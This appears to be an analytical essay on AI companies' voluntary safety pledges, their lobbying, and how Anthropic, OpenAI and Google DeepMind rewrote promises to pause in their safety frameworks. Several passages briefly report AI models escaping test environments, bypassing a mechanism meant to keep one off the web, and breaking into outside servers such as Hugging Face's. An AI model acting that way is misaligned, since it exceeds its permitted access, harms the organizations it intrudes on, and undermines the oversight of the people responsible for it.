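| Chance that a campaign succeeds | Smallest promise that prevents it | Industry's expected cost if it promises nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 60 | 75 |
| 50% | 40 | 50 |
| 40% | 25 | 40 |
| 30% or less | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, both sides gain from the promise. The industry pays 60 instead of an expected 75, and the public gets 60 instead of the 45 it could expect from a campaign after costs. If the chance of a law later falls to 40%, a promise of 25 is enough, and the industry would like to withdraw the other 35. The public also has to be able to check whether the industry keeps its promise. If the industry promises 60 and does 30, the public ends up with less than the 45 it could have expected from a campaign.

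The threat of a law makes regulatory goodwill valuable to AI labs. If labs' commitments change with the resource they lack most, we would expect them to promise governments more when laws are likely than when they are unlikely.

Maxwell and colleagues used membership of conservation groups as a measure of the threat of regulation, and found that companies released less toxic pollution when membership grew. Growing membership may also mean that more customers avoid polluters, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of that threat. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* tests the other half of the theory, that promises reduce the demand for laws. In its experiments, fairly modest voluntary environmental programmes made voters, activists and government officials less inclined to seek stricter rules. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry took part, which would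 give AI labs a reason to sign pledges together.

### The chemical industry's Responsible Care

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. The industry's main trade association responded in October 1989 with Responsible Care, a code of conduct that every member had to adopt.

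The code contained more than 100 management practices but let each company choose its own targets. King and Lenox point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that a company could meet the waste-reduction requirement by using less paper in its offices. Chief executives signed a yearly self-assessment that no outsider had to check. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled anyone for falling short.

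King and Lenox found that members were dirtier than other chemical companies in their line of business when the programme began, and then improved more slowly. The slower improvement was no longer statistically significant once they controlled for fixed differences between companies, so they were cautious about saying that the programme had done harm, but more confident that it had not helped. Toxic emissions from the whole industry fell by nearly half over the period, so a member could have truthfully reported a large reduction that had nothing to do with the code.

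Companies that join Responsible Care may differ from others in ways that also affect pollution, so Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* predicts a company's membership partly from conditions at its other plants, such as how much of their pollution fell under strict federal standards. It follows 1,523 firms from 1988 to 2001 and finds that members' plants did not reduce pollution, relative to their size, any more than comparable plants did. In several estimates, membership raised toxic air pollution by 7–9%, which would cancel about a year of the average plant's progress. The paper also cites research on the association's confidential documents, which concluded that Responsible Care was a publicity effort to keep regulation away.

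These findings are compatible with those of Maxwell and colleagues, because the threat of a law can make companies pollute less even if signing a joint code adds nothing. King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the nuclear industry's self-regulation, which had a federal regulator behind it. That industry's own inspection body twice passed its findings on a plant to the regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox suggest that voluntary codes need well-informed outsiders who can impose penalties.

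### Four pledges and their political climates

AI companies have made four main joint pledges at the invitation of governments.

| Pledge | Companies that signed | What they promised | Prospect of a law |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | 7, rising to 16 within a year | To test models before release, protect their weights, label AI-made content and report risks | The White House was preparing an executive order and wanted legislation |
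| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 16 at first | To publish a safety framework, set limits on severe risks, and stop if safeguards cannot keep a model within them | The European Union and California were both advancing bills |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence, September 2026 | 6 | To set up internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee | The president opposed new rules, but a run of safety failures had caused alarm |
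| Paris Call, November 2026 | 10, with 6 countries | To allow outside testing "where appropriate" and share alerts about serious incidents | The European Union already had an AI law |

None of these pledges lets officials inspect a company or fine it for breaking a promise. American consumer law forbids deceptive claims, so a company that claimed to have run tests it never ran could be sued, but a vague promise is hard to prove false. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six ways of governing AI and rates the labs' voluntary commitments as the weakest design.

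The first seven companies to sign were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) announced their pledges together with plans for an executive order and bipartisan legislation. When eight more companies signed that September, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called the pledges a "bridge to government action". The pledges would last only until regulations "covering substantially the same issues" took effect, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023). The government therefore wanted the pledges to be a first step towards a law.

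The companies gave up little when they signed, because the July pledges covered only models more powerful than any then available, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. Despite the pledges, President Biden signed an executive order in October that required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests, though Congress passed no general AI law.

On 21 May 2024, the day companies signed the Seoul commitments, EU governments gave final approval to the AI Act and California's Senate passed SB 1047, an AI safety bill. The Seoul text contains the strongest promise in any of the four pledges, that a company will "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it can't bring the risks below its limits. But each company sets its own limits, with advice from governments "as appropriate", so a company that sets them high enough will never have to stop. A company may also change its approach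 if it publishes the reasons. *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, a commentary written at the time, complained that the contents of existing frameworks and companies' compliance with them received almost no attention. The same combination of detailed procedures, self-chosen targets and no penalties had failed in the chemical industry.

Some supporters saw the Seoul pledge as a step towards regulation. In the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio said that regulation would "obviously" have to accompany the pledge, and xAI's safety adviser, Dan Hendrycks, expected it to help lay the foundation for national laws. If the results of the environmental experiments also hold for AI, a pledge by so many leading companies may instead have made officials feel less need for a law.

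### When the threat receded

Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. In February his vice-president, JD Vance, told a summit in Paris that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". If the companies had made their pledges only to avoid an American law, they could have started to drop them at that point.

No major lab publicly withdrew its pledges. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) added more signatories on 7 February, and Meta and xAI published their first frameworks that month, around the deadline set in Seoul. This counts against the simplest version of the theory, although keeping the pledges required little of the labs and some threat of regulation remained from Europe and American states. One small sign of retreat came in March, when TechCrunch reported that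 Anthropic had deleted the White House commitments from its website. The company replied that it still stood by them.

The 2026 Accord is harder to explain as an attempt to prevent a law, since Trump had resisted calls for new safety rules. But Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all recently disclosed that their models had reached systems outside their test environments. On 29 September, the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia signed the Accord at the White House, along with Elon Musk for xAI and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that the text creates no new legal requirements, though it states that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense.

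Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and told the industry to police itself. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports differing interpretations of the Accord. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility".

The companies offered Trump little that was new. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, notes that they had already adopted several of the practices, and that such controls do not always work. The OpenAI model behind the break-in at Hugging Face had bypassed a mechanism meant to keep it off the web. Unlike the Seoul commitments, the Accord's four layers include no promise to stop. The Accord goes further than the 2023 pledge on auditing, since it requires an outsider to check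 whether a company's controls work. The 2023 pledge required only that independent experts carry out some of the tests.

The content of the two White House pledges supports the scarcity claim better than their timing does, because governments chose when to hold the meetings. Under Biden, the companies promised research on bias, discrimination and privacy. The four layers they accepted under Trump concern dangerous capabilities, alignment and hacking. They also signed a text that used "super intelligence", the term Trump ordered federal agencies to adopt that same day. The labs were evidently willing to sign what each administration wanted, as resource dependence theory predicts.

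The Paris Call followed on 9 November. The signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not Google or Meta, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). Google and Meta do a lot of business in Europe, so they had reason to want its governments' goodwill. But a voluntary pledge may have been less useful to them there because the EU already had a binding law and they could no longer prevent one.

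### Did the companies keep the 2023 commitments?

The most thorough check is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, which divides the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company offers rewards to outsiders who report faults. Two researchers separately answered every question for each of the 16 companies, using what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 answers and settled the rest with their colleagues.

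Apple, which signed a year after the first group, scored lowest, at 13%, compared with an average of 53%. The lowest-scoring item was protecting model weights. Its average is 17% in the study's summary but 23% in the detailed table, because the data company Palantir has no points for it in the summary and full marks in the table.

High scores can also be misleading. The average score for labelling AI-made content was 92%, partly because companies that make no images or audio passed automatically. Meta got credit for protecting children because it works with child-safety organizations, even though encryption on its platforms makes abuse harder to detect.

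Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements with the US AI Safety Institute. If companies had signed the commitments mainly to win officials' goodwill, more of them should have shared such information. However, only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, so some may have shared it without saying so publicly. Companies have a better reason to be secretive about how they protect model weights, because a detailed account of their defences could help a thief.

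The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that signed in September. The researchers suspect that the first group's ordinary business already suited the commitments better. They had no scores from before the pledge and none for companies that never signed, so the study can't show whether signing changed how companies behaved. King and Lenox could test this in the chemical industry because American law required factories to report their toxic releases whether or not their owners had joined the programme. AI companies had no comparable duty to report on their safety work.

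### What labs told legislators

Sam Altman testified to the US Senate on 16 May 2023 and proposed a new agency that would license AI models above a certain level of capability and could revoke those licences. When he testified again on 8 May 2025, with the Trump administration opposed to new rules, he said it would be "disastrous" to require government approval before companies released powerful AI.

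This looks like the change the theory predicts, but OpenAI had resisted actual laws even when Altman was calling for regulation. *Time* reported in June 2023 that the company had lobbied European officials to soften the AI Act, arguing in 2022 that its GPT-3 model should not count as high-risk in itself. The AI Act was a draft law with fines, whereas Congress was nowhere near creating the licensing agency Altman proposed, so his proposal placed little burden on OpenAI. Licensing might even have helped a leading lab like OpenAI by making it harder for new competitors to start.

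California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive models to adopt safety plans and allowed the state's attorney general to sue them. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, although all three had signed the Seoul commitments on the day it passed the state Senate. OpenAI argued that Congress should make such rules, which is a reasonable objection to a state law, but the bill would have let an official enforce promises much like those the companies had just made voluntarily. Anthropic asked for changes, got many of them, and then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Musk supported the bill. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

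In March 2025, OpenAI openly proposed to the Trump administration the kind of trade that Maxwell and colleagues had modelled. AI companies would cooperate voluntarily with the federal government and get relief from state AI laws in return. This is the best evidence that a lab saw voluntary measures as a way to avoid regulation. It also shows that the threat of regulation had shifted from the federal government to the states.

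Companies can also fight the threat directly. In August 2025, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz helped fund Leading the Future, a campaign group with more than $100 million to spend on candidates who favoured light, uniform federal rules. Brockman gave his own money, so the donation was not strictly OpenAI's. Meta also set up campaign groups, while Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group that supports AI safeguards.

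Such spending makes it harder to win a law, so the industry can prevent a campaign with a smaller promise. In the earlier example, suppose the spending raises the cost of a successful campaign for regulation from 30 to 45. At a 75% chance of success, the smallest promise that prevents the campaign falls from 60 to 40. The industry would therefore gain if it spent less than 20.

### Backing a law when the White House opposed it

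In September 2025, Anthropic endorsed another California bill, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Newsom signed it that month. In a reply to critics that Mowshowitz reproduces, Amodei writes that Anthropic played a key part in the law when this was "politically perilous" and AI regulation was "very unpopular". He adds that it argued for a stronger version than the one that passed.

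Amodei is right that supporting regulation can hurt a lab politically. In October Sacks accused Anthropic of pursuing "regulatory capture", or seeking rules that would favour itself. But regulation was less unpopular than Amodei suggests. In July the US Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill.

Anthropic had already published a safety framework, so SB 53 required relatively little new work from it. That can't have given it much of an advantage, though, because OpenAI and Google had frameworks too. OpenAI was more guarded about the bill and asked California to accept compliance with federal or European arrangements instead.

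Anthropic's support for SB 53 is the clearest case here of a lab giving up federal goodwill for a law. It refutes the scarcity claim only if federal goodwill was what Anthropic lacked most. The company had just raised $13 billion, was still short of chips, and had not yet clashed with the Pentagon over military uses of Claude. Annoying the White House would probably have hurt it less in 2025 than a year later.

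By autumn 2026 a federal law seemed more likely, and Anthropic shared a draft of one with Congress. Mowshowitz called the leaked text a variation on an existing proposal, the Frontier Act, stronger in some ways and weaker in others. He thought it was not clearly better than no law, because it would have overridden so much state law. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode argued that it seemed designed to stop states from blocking dangerous AI systems while making it very hard for the federal government to do so. Amodei accepted that the company could have better handled both the draft and a letter telling Congress that Claude's break-ins at outside organizations came from a "misconfiguration" rather than misaligned goals. Anthropic later retreated from that letter.

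Like OpenAI's proposal of March 2025, the draft would have freed the labs from state laws. But OpenAI offered voluntary cooperation in return, while Anthropic offered binding federal rules. The theory predicts a larger offer when a law is more likely. However, the two companies had different policies from the start, and Amodei had already suggested in June 2025 that a federal transparency standard could replace state laws. A better test would be whether OpenAI also accepted binding federal rules once Congress seemed ready to pass them.

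## Safety frameworks: how promises to stop were rewritten

A lab that promises to stop if its models become too dangerous may have to give up months of progress and keep paying staff and suppliers while its rivals continue. Labs make such promises in their safety frameworks, which the Seoul commitments required signatories to publish. Anthropic made the clearest one in its September 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) and removed it in February 2026.

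### From a warning sign to a pause

A typical framework has four steps:

1. The lab describes an ability that would make a model dangerous, such as helping someone with an ordinary science degree to build a biological weapon. This is the capability threshold.
2. It tests new models for signs that they are near the threshold.
3. It sets out the safeguards that a model above the threshold needs, such as filters that block dangerous answers and security that keeps thieves from copying the weights.
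4. It states what it will do if a model reaches the threshold before the safeguards are ready.

Without the fourth step, a lab could find a danger, lack the safeguards and carry on.

Anthropic (2023) grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modeled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. ASL-2 applied to the models of the time. Before training a model that needed ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic would have to secure the weights well enough that criminals and terrorists were unlikely to steal them. Before releasing one, it would have to have experts try and fail to get help from the model that could contribute to a catastrophe.

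A model gains abilities during training, so the timing of the tests matters. Anthropic measured progress in effective compute, which is roughly the computing power a model would have needed if training methods had never improved. It planned to test after every fourfold increase, and designed the tests to trigger at about a sixth of the dangerous level. Call that level $D$. A model that just avoids triggering the tests at $D/6$ can grow at most fourfold before the next ones, which takes it to

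$$4 \times \frac{D}{6} = \frac{2}{3}D.$$

Training would therefore stop in time if Anthropic had estimated $D$ correctly. A year later, Anthropic dropped the sixfold margin because it no longer thought anyone could predict such a margin with confidence.

If the safeguards were not ready, the policy committed Anthropic to "pause the scaling" of its models, delay their release, or both. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement for the British government, called this "perhaps the most notable aspect of the RSP". When Anthropic announced the policy, it wrote that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety work falls behind. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from a research centre on AI governance, also treats the pause as a commitment. Anthropic also promised to "manage our plans and finances to support a pause in model training".

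### How the exceptions grew

The 2023 policy allowed a narrow exception. Anthropic could imagine loosening its restrictions, after consulting governments, in an "extreme emergency" such as a rogue state racing towards a global catastrophe. Ordinary competition did not qualify. In a footnote about avoiding a "race to the bottom", Anthropic wrote that other companies' models posing a catastrophic risk "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to".

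Thirteen months later, another footnote, in version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), reversed this. Anthropic wrote that it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection and seriously endangered the world. It reasoned that its own addition to the risk would then be small. If it lowered the safeguards, it would publicly acknowledge the overall danger and invest heavily in persuading the US government to regulate.

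In version 2.0, Anthropic kept the commitment to pause but replaced the promise about finances with one to "set expectations with internal stakeholders" about possible pauses. It listed neither this change nor the new footnote in the changelog.

Anthropic made smaller changes to its safety policy in the period before it first activated ASL-3. In the policy's first year, Anthropic had run one set of tests three days late, and version 2.0 lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six. In March 2025 the company dropped its promise to define each safety level's tests before building models at the level below. On 14 May it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, and later that month it activated ASL-3.

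Anthropic gave a reason for each change. It argued, for example, that the few employees able to steal a model added little to the risk. But it relaxed the security standard days before having to meet it. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was still a "public commitment not to train or deploy models" that could cause a catastrophe unless adequate safeguards were in place.

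| Version | If the safeguards are not ready | If a rival is less careful |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Pause training or delay release | No exception, short of an extreme emergency |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Find an equally strong stopgap, or else withdraw the model and pause training | Anthropic may lower its own safeguards |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Delay only if Anthropic is clearly ahead, or if all its close rivals have strong safeguards | No duty to delay |
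| 3.4, July 2026 | As in 3.0, but Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases too | No duty to delay |

### What replaced the pause

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what others do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The recommendations for the industry are stricter. For AI that can greatly speed up research, they call for security that would defeat even well-resourced attackers and strong evidence that the models have no dangerous goals. Anthropic wrote of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

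Anthropic still makes a conditional promise to delay, now in an appendix. It applies if Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, or if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the catastrophic risks. The second condition fails if even one of those competitors has not contained them. If there were four close competitors and each independently had an 80% chance of containing the risks, the chance that all four would do so would be only 41%.

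Anthropic must also now publish a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining how dangerous its models are and why it considers the benefits worth the risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the second of these, came out in August 2026. Its section on misaligned models alone defends eight claims and includes a review of the argument by Claude. If a report on a highly capable model leaves out so much that readers can't judge its conclusions, an outside expert must see the full text and publish a review. If Anthropic justifies going ahead mainly by pointing to the risks that other developers create anyway, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve.

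The other duty is a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals with dates, which Anthropic describes as "not hard commitments but rather public goals". One goal was to build an internal method that finds ways around its weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company finished this work on 6 October 2026, almost three months early.

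Outsiders can check a dated goal like this more easily than they could have checked whether Anthropic was ready to pause. But if Anthropic misses one, it faces only some embarrassment, and it chooses and grades the goals itself.

### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change when it published version 3.0.

Anthropic had found the thresholds ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and by the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available. This explains why Anthropic wanted different tests, but not why it dropped the pause, because version 2.0 already required it to treat a model as over a threshold if it could not show that the model was below it. Anthropic says it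 followed that rule, but that its own uncertainty made it hard to persuade other companies and governments to act.

Anthropic's second reason was an "anti-regulatory political climate". It had hoped that governments would impose binding rules on all AI companies by the time the most demanding safeguards became necessary, but governments had not done so.

Anthropic also believed that no company could achieve some of those safeguards alone. It cited a report by the research organization RAND, which describes security against the most capable states as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies. This is the weakest justification for dropping a promise to pause, because the promise was meant for exactly the case where nobody can yet build a safeguard. In 2023 Anthropic had warned that higher levels might require "research or technical breakthroughs", and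 it had promised to pause if its models got ahead of them.

The policy's stronger argument is Anthropic's fear that if a careful lab stops alone, the least careful labs will set the pace and the careful lab will lose its ability to do safety research. Suppose five labs each add 2 percentage points to the yearly risk of a catastrophe, for a total of about 10%. If one paused, it would remove its own 2 points, but without its safety research, the other four labs' combined risk would rise from 8 points to 11. The pause would then increase the total from 10% to 11%.

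But all five labs can reason this way. If each believes its own research is that valuable, none pauses and the risk stays at 10%, although it would fall to zero if all five paused. A lab is also a poor judge of how much the world would lose without its research, because the answer determines whether it may keep selling its products.

Critics objected less to the argument than to the reversal. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it "broke promises that many people relied upon when making important decisions". A researcher who had joined Anthropic because of its promise to pause would have good reason to agree. Anthropic can answer that it always called the policy a living document, but in 2023 it told readers to expect mostly "incremental" updates, such as a new safety level.

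Anthropic withdrew the promise openly, before it had to choose between pausing and breaking its word. It says it considered and rejected an alternative, which was to define the higher safety levels so loosely that it would always meet them. That would have been closer to decoupling, and outsiders might not have noticed. But people who had relied on the promise to pause still lost its protection.

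### The threshold Anthropic met in November

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026, strengthening some parts and loosening others. Version 3.1 added that Anthropic might pause even when the policory didn't require it. Version 3.2 let the trust request outside reviews and gave it a say over who conducts them. Version 3.3, however, changed the threshold for the worst biological weapons from a model that can "significantly help" a capable team to one that can replace a world-leading specialist, which seems harder to reach. Version 3.4 reduced the group of employees entitled to see complete Risk Reports from all regular staff to at least 200 people.

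Anthropic also twice rewrote its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the threshold is met if its models could replace all its researchers at a competitive cost. It is also met if progress reaches double the normal rate, or Anthropic expects it to, with automation plausibly responsible for much of the increase. In Anthropic's example, compute and efficiency each normally grow threefold in a year, for a ninefold improvement. Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one, an improvement of $9^2 = 81$ times.

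METR reviewed this part of the August Risk Report with access to the full text. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a rate of 1.97 from Anthropic's confidential figures. In Anthropic's example, that would be a $9^{1.97}$-fold improvement, or about 76 times instead of 81. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July, although most researchers involved at both organizations leaned towards thinking it had not. This uncertainty supports Anthropic's complaint that thresholds are hard to apply.

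On 9 November 2026, Anthropic judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The next day, nine days before its shares began trading, it told investors that it had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. The *Financial Times* then reported that Anthropic had activated part of the RSP, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026).

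Meeting the threshold commits Anthropic to log and monitor all its critical AI development, attempt ambitious security projects, systematically examine its models' behaviour and report the findings to an outside reviewer, but not to stop. The 2024 policy would probably have been much harder to satisfy. It barred Anthropic from training or deploying a dangerous model without the required safeguards, and Anthropic expected then that a dramatic acceleration would require security against state-backed thieves. Under that rule, Anthropic might have had to announce a halt to training in the week before the largest share sale on record.

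Anthropic did pause general releases of new advanced models at the end of the month (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*), but the RSP had left that decision to the company.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. Under it, OpenAI rated models low, medium, high or critical in four areas, including cybersecurity and biological weapons. OpenAI would not release a model still rated high after safeguards, or further develop one still rated critical. In April 2025 OpenAI reduced the ratings to two thresholds. A model at High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at Critical also needs them during development.

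The April 2025 version also lets OpenAI lower its own requirements if another developer releases a system that has High or Critical abilities but lacks comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, announce the change and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. Its safeguards must also remain stronger than the other developer's. This makes the clause stricter than Anthropic's 2024 footnote, which contained no such minimum.

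A model first reached the Critical threshold in 2026. In August, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face's servers, OpenAI published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which describes how new safeguards were guiding the pace of its work. In *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September, the company concluded that its Astra model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance, and therefore needed stronger safeguards. OpenAI still applied its April 2025 framework, although Constantin (2026) had reported two weeks earlier, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that a new version was coming.

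A framework also depends on the people who apply it. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that in July OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described safeguards at every stage, from isolated test environments during research to monitoring after release.

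Google DeepMind followed in May 2024 with its Frontier Safety Framework, under which it defines "critical capability levels", tests for early warnings of them and matches each level to protections against theft and misuse. In the first version, Google planned to pause development or release if the protections were not ready. It published a second version on 4 February 2025, the day it removed its pledge on weapons, and described some protections as recommendations for the whole industry. Google argued that these protections would benefit society much less if only some developers adopted them, and that its own adoption might depend on what others did. In a third version, in September 2025, it added harmful manipulation to the dangers and wrote more about models that might resist human control.

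Google separated its own duties from the industry's a year before Anthropic did, and attracted far less criticism. It had less to retract because it had never promised a pause as prominently as Anthropic had.

### Competition or scarcity?

Between October 2024 and April 2025, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all made their safeguards depend partly on those of their rivals. Google was not short of the money and chips that the other two needed, so scarcity can't easily explain its change.

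Competition explains the similarity better. Each lab gives careless rivals as the reason for the exception, and none mentions money or chips. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, told *Time* in February 2026 that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were racing ahead. Anthropic's draft prospectus also emphasized the need to keep releasing models to stay competitive, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026). However, labs choose which reasons to publish, and blaming reckless rivals sounds better than citing impatient investors. The labs may also have copied one another. Anthropic notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted "broadly similar frameworks" within months of its own, and escape clauses could have spread the same way, although the three labs worded theirs differently.

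But competition alone can't explain the timing. Anthropic already had strong rivals in 2023, when it considered their behaviour and rejected it as an excuse. By 2026, it was likely to have to give up more to keep its promise. On 10 February, two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) noted that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automated research.

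A pause had also become far more expensive. Three months of idle machines would have wasted about $108 million at Anthropic's 2023 rate of spending, and nearly $9 billion under its cloud contracts of autumn 2026. If the chance of having to pause had risen from 5% to 50%, the expected cost would have grown from about $5 million to more than $4 billion. Some of those contracts are newer than version 3.0, and a pause would not necessarily idle every machine, so the figures only show how fast the cost was growing. OpenAI also kept its cap on profits and its AGI clause with Microsoft until they threatened to become expensive.

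Scarcity may therefore have made a pause harder to bear, but there is only weak evidence that a particular shortage prompted the revision. Anthropic announced a $30 billion funding round twelve days before version 3.0, so investors had committed that money while the promise to pause was still in force. The closeness of the two dates is also weak evidence of a link, because Anthropic announced large investments often, in March, September and November 2025 and in February and April 2026. About 85% of the days between the first and last of these announcements were within two months of one, so a revision on a random date would probably also have looked connected to fundraising.

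Government pressure is a slightly better explanation. Anthropic blamed the political climate, and a lab can more safely promise less when a law is unlikely. But its footnote about rivals came before the presidential election of November 2024. On the day it published version 3.0, the US defence secretary was pressing Amodei to drop Anthropic's limits on military use, and Anthropic refused. The Pentagon was not asking it to remove the pause, so a wish to please the government does not explain the removal well.

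Competition better explains what the three labs changed, but the rising cost of a pause better explains when Anthropic went further. Internal documents could overturn this conclusion. Drafts of version 3.0 would show when Anthropic first thought of dropping the pause and whether finance staff or safety staff proposed it. Contracts or correspondence in which an investor or cloud supplier objected to a possible pause would be strong evidence for the scarcity explanation.

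How the labs respond to a common rule would be even more informative. If competition prevents a lab from promising to stop, the lab should accept a binding limit that applies equally to its rivals, even while short of money and chips. If scarcity is the obstacle, it should resist the limit, because it would still have the same bills during a pause. In June 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both called for a global slowdown, but Stan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO*, points out that they also released flagship models and filed for share sales within the same fortnight. In November Amodei went further and proposed legislation with speed limits on AI that improves itself. Anthropic risks little by supporting such a law until Congress is close to passing one. A better test will be which version its lobbyists support when the limits would apply to a model it is already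 training.

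## Commitments kept at a cost

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI refused a customer's terms, held back finished models and delayed training new ones. If labs' promises depended only on which resource they lacked most, no lab would keep a promise that meant giving up that resource. The two labs may have given up something valuable for a principle. They may also have done so to secure something else they needed, such as loyal staff, customers' trust or public support.

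### Anthropic refuses the Pentagon's terms

Anthropic won a contract worth up to $200 million from the US Department of Defense in July 2025. Early in 2026 the department, by then renamed the Department of War, demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which attack without a human decision.

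The refusal was narrow. During the dispute, the armed forces were using a system that included Claude to identify and prioritize targets in Iran, according to a Washington Post report cited in *The Anthropic–OpenAI feud and their Pentagon dispute expose a deeper problem* (Goldman, 2026). Palantir built the system, which grew out of the project Google left in 2018.

On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, said that he would label the company a supply chain risk and that no military contractor could do business with it. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department the same day. It accepted the wording about lawful purposes, but said the contract ruled out domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. In a leaked message to staff, Dario Amodei called OpenAI's account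 "safety theater".

The contract was small. The full $200 million, if spent in one year, would have been about 1% of Anthropic's annualized revenue, which Goldman put at more than $19 billion in early March. Hegseth's threat to contractors was far more dangerous. Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply Anthropic's computers and also sell to the military, so the threat, taken literally, would have cut Anthropic off from most of its chips. The department's formal notice was narrower and covered only the use of Claude in military contracts.

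Anthropic sued, and on 26 March a federal judge in San Francisco suspended the government's measures while the case continued. In April, an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a second designation made under a different law. Neither ruling settled who was right. Anthropic's business did not visibly suffer in the first days, and its annualized revenue rose 36% in the two weeks to early March. Goldman attributes the company's growth largely to demand for its coding models, so the refusal may have had little to do with the increase.

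The refusal may have helped Anthropic with researchers and with customers who want a supplier that keeps its word, but it endangered the supply of chips that the company badly needed. The dispute is the best evidence here against the scarcity claim if Anthropic's leaders understood this danger before 27 February, but much weaker evidence if they expected only to lose a small contract. Their messages from that week would show what they expected.

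The comparison with OpenAI also counts against the claim. Both companies needed enormous amounts of money and computing power and were moving towards a share sale, yet only OpenAI signed. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters* (2026), by the legal scholars Ofer Eldar and Mark Ørberg, attributes the difference to corporate structure. Anthropic exists mainly to develop AI safely, so it can't easily defend a controversial contract as a source of income. OpenAI can, because some of its profits may go to a foundation that pays for medical research and other charitable work.

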